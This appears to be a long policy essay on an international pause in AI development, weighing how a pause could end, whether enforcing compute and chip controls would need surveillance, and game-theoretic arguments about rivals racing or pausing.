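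In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks the risk that AI development would never restart is low, because forever is a very long time and people are unlikely to forget about a technology that could do them so much good. She compares someone who fears a permanent pause to a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again.

Critics fear that the people who wanted to restart AI development would keep losing to people who preferred to wait, or that nobody would have the authority to approve a restart. Their concern isn't really that AI would be forgotten, just as nuclear power was not forgotten in Germany.

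Grace's other point is a better response. She thinks people who refuse to pause for fear of permanence treat their own generation as far more capable of acting than later ones, and accept huge risks so that they can make the decision themselves. If people in 2060 understand AI better than we do and still choose to wait, they may have good reasons. They could also reverse a pause, whereas nobody could reverse extinction.

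There are two good answers to the argument that people in 2060 could choose to end the pause. They might not be free to choose if enforcing the pause had created a dictatorship. And people who die in the meantime can't benefit if the pause ends later. On the person-affecting view, a 40-year pause is almost as bad for a 60-year-old as a permanent one.

Grace also argues that too much regulation would do minuscule harm compared with too little. wolajacy, by contrast, considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. If never building superintelligence would be as bad as extinction, a pause that lowers the chance of extinction from 20% to 5% is worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below about 16%. If a permanent pause would be only half as bad as extinction, the limit rises to 33%. For someone who thinks that a pause would lower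 the chance of extinction from 2% to 0.5%, and that a permanent pause would be as bad as extinction, the limit is only 1.5%.

People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe can accept a fairly large chance that a pause would become permanent, but even a small chance should worry people who think catastrophe is unlikely. Grace is right that a pause would probably end eventually, but someone who already thinks the risk from AI is very low needs more assurance than that.

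### Expiry dates and lifting conditions

The obvious remedy is to decide in advance how the pause will end, but past treaties offer little guidance. Finke examined eight arms control and environmental agreements, and none sets criteria for ending the agreement once it has succeeded. They mostly cover how a country can leave early. A treaty with no exit rules is riskier, because under international law it normally ends only when every member agrees, so a single country could keep it in force.

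The fear of permanence can also be exaggerated, because treaties between rival powers often break down. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no time limit, and the United States left it in 2002. Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, which had limited the size of warships since 1922. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

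An expiry date, often called a sunset clause, has the advantage that the pause can end without anyone having to judge whether AI is safe, but this means it may end while AI is still dangerous. Finke adds that developers confident of the date could spend the last months preparing for a burst of activity, and that everyone with an interest would lobby hard as the date approached.

A sunset clause forces politicians to vote but doesn't determine how they vote. The American ban on many semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, ended on schedule because Congress did not renew it. California's ban on cloning also had a time limit, but legislators made the ban permanent.

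Lifting conditions are better in principle because they tie the end of the pause to safety. Scher and colleagues suggest several for their draft treaty:

- Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field.
- There is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent the misuse and spread of dangerous AI.
- A globally monitored project develops AI with due caution.

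World leaders might also want answers to unemployment, concentrated power and international instability. Each added condition makes a restart less likely. If each has an 80% chance of being met within 20 years, independently of the others, the chance of meeting the original four is 41%, and adding these three lowers it to 21%. The true figures should be higher, because a world that met some conditions would probably be better at meeting the others, but a long list could still easily make the pause permanent without anyone intending it.

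Building a track record during a halt would also be difficult, because researchers could not study the more advanced systems their methods were meant for. The monitored project might help, if governments let it build such systems carefully while everyone else waited. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that governments could lift a halt once there was "justified confidence" that further development would not cause catastrophe, and allow more activities as understanding improved. This standard is lower than proof, so it partly answers Barnett, but somebody would still have to decide when it had been met.

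A concrete test would leave less room for argument, but it could be wrong. In one of Finke's examples, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test problems. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people beat all ten within five days. A government that had made the first test its condition for lifting the pause would have lifted it too early.

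Approving a restart is harder than ordering a stop. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, calls these "green-lighting" and "red-lighting". An international body would have to evaluate a new system before approving it, and he thinks this would be difficult without sharing valuable algorithms among countries that don't trust each other. Governments might therefore agree on a halt and leave the restart for later, which is the situation Barnett feared.

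Finke's compromise is a treaty that lasts five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for lifting the pause. If the members cannot agree on the conditions by then, they can extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a non-member catching up. This protects well against a permanent pause, because continuing it requires agreement. But a government eager to resume development could refuse every proposed condition and wait for the treaty to expire.

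In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposes a pause that could end without any test of safety. He wants AI research and development to stop as soon as possible while the United States tries hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume, as slowly as possible without falling behind, so a unilateral American pause would not continue indefinitely. If the talks succeeded, the agreement would need its own conditions for being lifted, and Lifland expects that many years of slowdown would be necessary to make the risk very small.

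Governments could also raise the limit on training compute in steps, as Finke envisages, to avoid a single, frightening restart. Each step would require less confidence than ending the pause altogether, and researchers could study the new systems before the next step. This would work badly if capabilities jumped from one limit to the next.

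## The fear that enforcement would require authoritarian control

However governments plan to end a pause, they have to enforce it until then. Matthew Barnett thinks this gets harder every year. His police-state argument from 2023, whose conclusion he admits is uncertain, has five steps:

1. Chips get cheaper and training methods get more efficient, so the cost of training an AI system of any given ability keeps falling.
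2. Eventually small groups could afford to train a dangerous one.
3. To stop them, governments would have to watch every computer that could do the job and suppress research that makes training cheaper.
4. Suitable computers and people with ideas would be all over the world, so this control would have to reach into ordinary life everywhere.
5. A pause that lasts for decades therefore needs something like a global police state.

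The first step is compatible with the rising cost of training frontier models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that this cost is growing 3.5-fold a year. It is growing because companies keep building more powerful systems, which a pause would stop. Enforcers would then have to worry about how cheaply somebody else could match the leading companies' last models, or go slightly beyond them.

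### How fast the cost falls

In 2023 Barnett thought that 10²⁴ FLOP might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI, and that this much computing cost about $1 million. He relied on Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which comes to about 10²⁴ in 30 years. This figure suggests what might be possible with learning methods as good as the brain's, which developers didn't have. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and none of those models could do nearly all human intellectual work.

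The same computing is now much cheaper. In 2025, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 and could perform 10²⁴ operations in two years. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. By late 2026, chips that could do the same work would therefore cost roughly $300,000, not counting electricity.

Better training methods probably reduce costs faster than cheaper chips do, but nobody knows by how much. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold a year. Ho now guesses tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6-fold when the model and its training data stay the same size. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's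 *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and its 60-fold figure comes from one of several ways of averaging the results.

If better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of *a* each year, and chips improve by a factor of 1.49, the cost of a banned training run falls to a hundredth in ln(100) / ln(1.49 × *a*) years:

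| Yearly gain from better methods | Whose estimate | Years until the cost falls to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cheaper chips only | 11.5 |
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 5.3 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues in 2024 | 3.1 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 1.0 |

If development carried on as usual, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million within about five years, even on the lowest of these estimates.

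A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, even without a ban on research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach co-wrote, compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. In small experiments of 10¹⁵ FLOP, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result. At 30 times that size, it needed 26 times less. Most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 seem to come from two changes of this kind, which helped more as companies trained larger models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown. This is encouraging for supporters of a pause, though the first paper extrapolates from its experiments to runs at least 100,000 times larger.

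Ho thinks much of the progress comes instead from better training data, which a cap on compute would do less to slow. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% of the compute to train. During most proposed pauses, people could still use existing frontier models to train cheaper ones.

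### Bostrom's surveillance scenario

Barnett uses a scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" to show where enforcement could lead. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been good or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, for example, a tiny number of murderous people could destroy the world's cities. One protection Bostrom considered for such a world was to watch everybody all the time.

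In the scenario, everyone must wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. The tag continuously uploads video and sound, which computers interpret. If the computers detect something suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station checks the feed and can question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

Bostrom described what it might take to control a weapon that anyone could make, and he recognised that governments could abuse such a system. The scenario would fit AI only if people could train a dangerous model on something like a home computer, which is far from possible today. But the surveillance tags he imagined have become more realistic since 2019, because current AI can interpret speech and video. A government could therefore build much of Bostrom's system without breaking a pause on more advanced AI.

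### What the draft treaty would control

Supporters of a pause propose something much narrower. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 concentrates on large, expensive equipment and the people who know how to use it:

| Subject | Main rules |
|---|---|
| New models | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs are free. |
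| Older models | No further training above 10²³ FLOP. |
| Chips | Any connected group more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility within 120 days. |
| Registration | Countries list these chips and their locations, update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of transfers. |
| Inspections | Inspectors monitor declared sites continuously. They can also visit suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country. |
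| Research | No work on more capable general AI, more efficient AI chips or ways to train outside monitored sites. |
| Violators | Sanctions and visa bans come first. Cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes are a last resort. |

A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips. Other countries could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

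At the chip limit, sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach 10²⁴. Very few individuals own that many H100s, and a collection of old games consoles would come nowhere near the chip limit.

Most people would notice little at first. They could keep their computers and use existing chatbots, and companies could still develop AI for particular jobs, such as driving or medical diagnosis. A university department with a few dozen AI chips might have to move them to a monitored data center and use them remotely. People would lose some privacy, because inspectors could examine the data for any training run that needed approval. The data might include medical or bank records, although the draft has rules against copying or disclosing them.

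AI researchers would lose much more. The ban covers conducting, funding, teaching and publishing prohibited research. Officials from the United States and China could interview people who used to work in the field and monitor where they work now. Each country would also have to punish violations, and the Sanders and Casar bill in the United States includes prison terms.

The number of people enforcement would affect depends on how much expertise a banned project needs. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Governments could keep track of groups that size without watching everyone else. But millions of people, perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If cheaper methods and AI assistants made them capable of dangerous work, enforcement would look much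 more like what Barnett fears.

Democracies have restricted research before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

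The history of encryption supports the critics better. Until 1996 the United States controlled exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, but Phil Zimmermann's PGP program spread around the world within a few years of its release in 1991. AI methods are also mathematics and code, which people can copy almost for free. But unlike encrypting a message, training a large model still takes a lot of hardware.

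### Watching what people do with existing AI

The draft has a weakness that has grown since its publication. The draft lets people keep using existing AI because in August 2025 the models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. According to the AI Security Institute's letter, AI companies now use AI to build their next models. Banning people from doing the research would achieve much less if anyone could ask an AI system to do it.

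Inspectors might have to monitor how people use AI, as well as how companies train it. AI companies already check for users who want help making biological weapons, so they could also check for users doing banned AI research. Many people would dislike having governments involved in reading their chatbot conversations, but this would be much less intrusive than requiring everyone to wear a camera.

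Checking private computers would be much harder. The best models available for download each take up about a terabyte, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory. A group with half a million dollars could probably run one of these models without going over the treaty's limit, and nobody would see what it was doing.

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett argues that this is why governments should prepare early. He helped draft the treaty and is not the Barnett who opposes an indefinite pause. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control far smaller groups of chips, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

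Enforcement becomes much more intrusive if developers stop too late, so the fear of surveillance can also be a reason to pause sooner. This is a problem for supporters of a conditional pause, which might begin too late. Supporters of an immediate halt have a similar problem if AI companies already have models that can do much of the work of building a dangerous successor.

### Whether nuclear controls are a good precedent

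In reply to the police-state argument, David Manheim pointed out that nuclear controls have not produced a world dictatorship. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 members. Under it, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. American regulators also keep two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Hardly anyone outside the industry notices this monitoring, and similar monitoring of large data centers should be compatible with democracy.

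Critics have a good objection to the comparison with nuclear controls, which can survive some failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving it. Scher and colleagues think even one superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so the treaty they propose would have to stop every attempt to build one. That could justify more intrusive searches than nuclear inspectors have carried out.

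New ideas reduce the hardware needed to train an AI model much more than they reduce the equipment needed to build a nuclear bomb. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed threefold each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors would then have to find much smaller sites to catch the same kind of model. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 100 in a little over six years at threefold yearly progress, or in three years at tenfold.

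Some supporters of a pause reply instead that people and governments would abandon it sooner than accept totalitarian surveillance, which seems likely in most democracies. Barnett answers that his argument counts against an indefinite pause either way, because the pause would either collapse or require tyranny. But collapse would be a very different outcome from tyranny. A pause that collapsed after 15 years would still have given researchers those 15 years, and would leave behind a chip register and inspectors who were no longer needed. Barnett also notes that about 26% of people already live in closed autocracies, whose governments would need less persuading to keep the surveillance.

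### Control through the chip factories

Governments would find it easier to watch the factories that make AI chips than everyone who might use them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each type of equipment on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print those processors' finest patterns.

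Monitoring chip factories does nothing about chips that companies have already sold. The largest known data center has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Someone who diverted a thousandth of that, equivalent to 1,500 H100s, could complete a banned training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight days. Smugglers have already moved chips past American export controls, and Peter Barnett expects some governments to stockpile them if they see a ban coming.

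Belfield also accepts that control through chips would make much less sense if training methods improved greatly, or if developers learned to train large models across many small sites. AI companies are still publishing research on how to do this.

AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so a hidden stockpile would gradually fail or become obsolete if its owners could not replace it. Peter Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so a secret factory is unlikely in the near future. China already has a growing chip industry, but its factories are large enough to inspect if its government agrees. Barnett's police-state argument is therefore weaker when applied to hardware than to research. A chip register might become more reliable over its first ten or twenty years, while better training methods would keep spreading unless governments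 stopped people from developing them.

### Who would hold power

Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers, but they think unrestricted development is much more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that reliably obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control it with little public oversight, and they might gain enough economic and military power to rule permanently. A pause would give countries time to set up better controls before anyone builds a superintelligence.

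This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks continuing AI development is the option that protects freedom, but it depends on one developer getting far ahead. If several companies and countries had similar systems, they might keep one another in check, and a critic could reasonably prefer that to central control. The balance might not last if AI sped up its own development, because a lead of a few months could quickly become very large.

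The treaty would also concentrate power. Its Executive Council would start with only the United States and China, and either could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical staff. Together they could amend the treaty for every member, while other countries could only make suggestions. Visits to suspected sites would need the council's unanimous approval, so the United States or China could block a visit to its own territory.

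To prevent abuse, Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. These safeguards could work well where courts are independent, but they would do little for a Chinese researcher whose government used the treaty as an excuse to watch her.

Critics also worry that governments would exempt their own armed forces. The draft treaty does not exempt them, but it allows inspectors less physical access to sites that matter for national security and relies more on automated checks there. Scher and colleagues recognise that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. The European Union's AI Act already exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

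If a pause made the same exception for military work, companies and universities would stop while military laboratories continued in secret. The most advanced AI would then belong to the organisations best able to use it for coercion, and fewer outsiders could check its safety. For someone whose main fear is authoritarian power, this could easily be worse than no pause.

Supporters can point to the START treaties, which let the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, inspect each other's nuclear weapons sites despite deep distrust. Satellite images, electricity use and purchase records could also reveal a hidden data center without foreign inspectors having to enter it. But checking what a military computer is doing without learning military secrets is harder than counting missiles without learning them. The danger is probably greater if one country pauses alone, because no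 rival would be demanding to see its military sites.

### Ten years or fifty

How much surveillance a pause needs depends on how long it lasts and how well the ban on research works. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods, a thousand times the treaty's limit. The largest group of chips that the treaty leaves unmonitored would need about 2,000 years to train it. If better methods kept reducing the compute needed, the same chips could do it much faster:

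| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Training time after a 10-year pause | After a 50-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 770 years | 17 years |
| 1.2-fold | 320 years | 80 days |
| 3-fold | 12 days | Less than a second |

The last figure is absurd, since progress would surely reach some limit first. But the table shows why Peter Barnett expects governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Without those limits, a small group could train the dangerous model in under two weeks by the end of a ten-year pause.

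If a research ban were fairly effective, governments could enforce a ten-year pause without anything like a global police state. They would have to inspect data centers and chip factories, keep track of some researchers and probably monitor how people use the most capable existing models. That would be a real loss of freedom, particularly for academics, but most people's homes and computers could stay private. A sudden breakthrough could still undermine enforcement. The transformer alone produced roughly two years' worth of normal progress.

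A fifty-year pause is much harder to defend against Barnett's argument. Even if research improvements cut the compute needed only 1.2-fold a year, a small group could train the dangerous model in less than three months by the end of the pause. Governments would have to either suppress nearly all such progress in every country for half a century or keep lowering the 16-chip limit until it covered ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try. If the research ban failed, they would presumably have to accept an end to the pause.

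The political effects would also be harder to reverse after fifty years, when few officials would remember working without the controls. Barnett gives the example of East Germans, who were still more likely to vote for socialist politicians decades after reunification. Their case suggests that if a pause produced a police state, lifting the pause would not be enough to undo the damage. It does not show that a chip register would turn into a police state, because East Germans had already lived under one.

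## The objection that rivals would carry on

People who oppose a pause often say that somebody else would build the technology anyway. This objection combines three claims:

- A company that stops alone loses its place to competitors.
- A country that stops alone hands the lead to a rival.
- If the leading countries agreed to stop, at least one of them would break the agreement in secret.

A national law would stop a company's domestic competitors, and a treaty would stop rival countries, so someone who worries only about being overtaken has a reason to want a wider pause. Under a worldwide pause, the only remaining worry would be rivals who cheated in secret. Nora Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire*, doubts that governments could ever set up an effective global pause, and expects that if they did, it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

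### A company that stops alone

A company that paused while its rivals continued could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, as *Who Can Say No?* points out, and the world might be no safer. In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies said publicly that none of them could slow down alone. Their investors make slowing down even harder. The same paper cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these agreements run for years, and a company that stopped improving its models would struggle to pay for them.

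This objection is a good reason to doubt that any company would voluntarily stop for decades, but it applies much less to short halts. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the July attack on Hugging Face and is still one of the leading developers.

The public has little reason to care which company leads, unless the companies that carry on are less careful than those that pause. Critics expect them to be, because a voluntary pause appeals most to developers who already worry about safety. Suppose five companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first. Two are careful, and each would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it won. The other three are careless, and each would have a 30% chance. The overall risk is 22%, but it rises to 30% if the two careful companies stop.

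The example assumes that the careless companies take the same risks whatever their competitors do. With fewer competitors close behind, they might spend longer on safety. If that brought their risk below 22%, the pause would still have helped.

### A country that stops alone

Between countries, the usual way to present the problem is a game called the prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China each choose whether to pause or race. Each would most like to race while the other pauses. A joint pause is its second choice and a joint race its third, and the worst result is to pause alone. In this table 4 is the best result for a country and 1 the worst, with the American result first:

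| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by racing whether China pauses (a payoff of 4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 from a joint pause. Promising to pause doesn't help, since each would gain by breaking the promise.

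A lasting pause would need the cooperation of many more than two countries. Matthew Barnett compares the countries that stayed outside it to tax havens. A small country can attract a lot of business by taxing companies less than its neighbours. Similarly, a country that welcomed AI developers during a pause could attract researchers and investment from everywhere else, and it would stand to gain more the longer the pause lasted. *We're not ready*, although sympathetic to a worldwide pause, also predicts that many researchers would move if only some countries stopped. The selection effect would then apply between countries as it does between companies, and AI development would move to wherever the rules were weakest.

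A haven for frontier AI would be harder to set up than a tax haven, though. A tax haven needs little more than a company register and some lawyers, whereas an AI haven would need tens of thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. The few countries that control the supply of chips could refuse to sell them. Governments have also found a way to make tax havens less attractive. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax rate of 15%, and if a haven charges less, other countries can collect the difference. But the United States later won an exemption for its own multinationals, which suggests that this kind of pressure works much better on small countries than on a superpower, so the main difficulty is still the United States and China.

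How much the United States would lose by stopping alone depends on the size of its lead. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That estimate is almost a year old and can't cover unreleased models. If it is still about right, American companies could stop for roughly half a year before losing the lead, much less than the two years that *Pause For Thought* used as an example.

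A pause might gain more time because China is short of chips. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The best Nvidia chip Chinese companies can buy is the second-tier H200, and that month the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, including on chips they rent in other countries. Bessent has an obvious interest in saying the controls work. Still, a country with fewer chips would probably advance more slowly than American companies would have, and Chinese developers would no longer have newer American models to learn from.

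A one-year American halt might therefore erase less of the lead than the seven-month figure suggests, but a halt of well over ten years would almost certainly erase all of it.

### Where the two governments stand

In September 2026, President Trump cited the threat from China when he rejected calls for a slowdown from the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei, who had just published his three-step plan. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins".

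The Chinese foreign ministry also attacked Amodei's essay. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would put the United States and the world in grave danger, so the ministry may have disliked that claim more than the idea of slowing down.

The two governments did at least agree to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it isn't clear which incidents would count. Trump said at the time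 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

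Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders there that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, though he admitted that the technology had "some bad elements". Xi called for the two countries to work together on safety and keep AI under human control, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese account of their meeting describes no specific way of doing so. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

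Neither government has offered to pause. Xi gives up little by calling for safety while his country is behind, and in Shenzhen he also urged countries to adopt AI more widely. Even Amodei thinks the stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely. Critics can fairly say a treaty is a long way off, but the two governments' positions depend partly on what their leaders believe about the danger, and those beliefs could change.

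### When a pause would serve a country's own interest

The prisoner's dilemma leaves out the possibility that the race ends in disaster for both countries. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) add this possibility in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and find that a moratorium can then be in each country's selfish interest. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, but anyone can check their mathematics.

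In the model, two countries choose once whether to race or pause. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A winner that paused to work on safety has no such risk. Winning safely is worth 1. In the harshest version of the model, losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −C to both countries, whichever caused it. If C is 1, losing is halfway between winning safely and a catastrophe.

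Suppose the two countries are equally capable. Each has a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice. If one races while the other pauses, and speed matters a lot, the racer's chance is 82%. The average results for one country are then:

| What happens | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses and the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
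| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is below about 1.6, racing is better whatever the rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each country does best by matching its rival, so both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one the countries reach depends on trust. When C is 3, for example, each should pause if it is at least 48% sure that the other will. Above about 8.9, pausing is better even if the rival races, though only slightly when C is 10.

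The results differ if one country is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time after a joint pause. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses while the other country races. Trump fears this outcome, but the leader in the model accepts it because it would still win 62% of the time.

That is possible only because the model's pause is a temporary halt for safety work, and a country that pauses can still win the race. A country that stopped for decades while its rival carried on would have almost no chance of winning. If the rival were certain to succeed, pausing alone would never be worthwhile in this model, however terrible the catastrophe, because the rival would take the same 15% risk anyway.

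A joint halt with no end date needs a different calculation. While it lasts, neither country wins. Suppose each values that situation at *v*, somewhere between losing (0) and winning (1). A country that broke the halt and was certain to get superintelligence first would face a catastrophe probability of *p*. It would get 1 if all went well and −C if not, so it does better to keep the halt if:

p > (1 − v) / (1 + C)

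These are the lowest catastrophe probabilities at which keeping the halt pays:

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Halt worth 0.5 | Halt worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Many AI researchers' estimates are high enough to meet this condition. The median in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues was 5%, and at that level a government that set C at 10 would keep the halt. It is hard to see why a government would think everyone's death only slightly worse than coming second. But some politicians talk as if losing to a rival were nearly the worst thing that could happen, and for them C is small.

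A bigger problem is that governments act on their own estimates of the risk. A leader who put the risk at 1% and valued the halt at 0.5 would keep the halt only if C were above 49. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI, which suggests that his estimate is not high.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments are becoming more worried. They cite the 2023 open letter, President Biden's order on AI safety that October, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the following month, and the AI safety institutes that several countries set up afterward. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and hardly any of it is about what Chinese leaders think. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The condition for a joint halt is plausible if many researchers are right about the danger, but neither the American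 nor the Chinese government shows much sign of agreeing with them.

### Whether inspectors could catch a cheat

The formula assumes that a country could break the halt without being caught. If its rival found out in time to catch up, the two would race on equal terms and the cheating country would gain much less. A government that puts the catastrophe probability at 1%, C at 10 and the value of the halt at 0.5 would cheat if it were sure of not being caught, but not if it had more than about an 80% chance of being caught in time. Good inspections could therefore keep members from breaking a treaty even if they thought a catastrophe unlikely.

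Hostile governments have accepted such inspections before. *Who Can Say No?* gives the example of 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect their missile sites. Their treaty banned a class of ground-launched missiles, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. For 13 years, each country could station inspectors at the gates of one of the other's factories. The inspections ended in 2001, before the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

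The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and it worked much less well. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, some at sites that were disguised as civilian laboratories. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

Satellites can find large data centers, as they can missile factories, but it is harder to know what the chips inside are doing. If a treaty required countries to switch off all these data centers, inspectors could simply check that each site was using hardly any electricity. But if companies could still run existing models, inspectors would have to distinguish that work from training.

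One way to verify compliance with a treaty is to limit the data that can pass between groups of chips. Thousands of chips must exchange data constantly to train a large model, whereas a few can answer a customer's question. For training runs that the treaty allowed, developers could save copies of the model at intervals, and inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of the training to check that the records were accurate. Rival governments have yet to try either method on each other's data centers. Roussel and colleagues concede that the lack of ways to verify an agreement could defeat even a moratorium that served both countries' interests.

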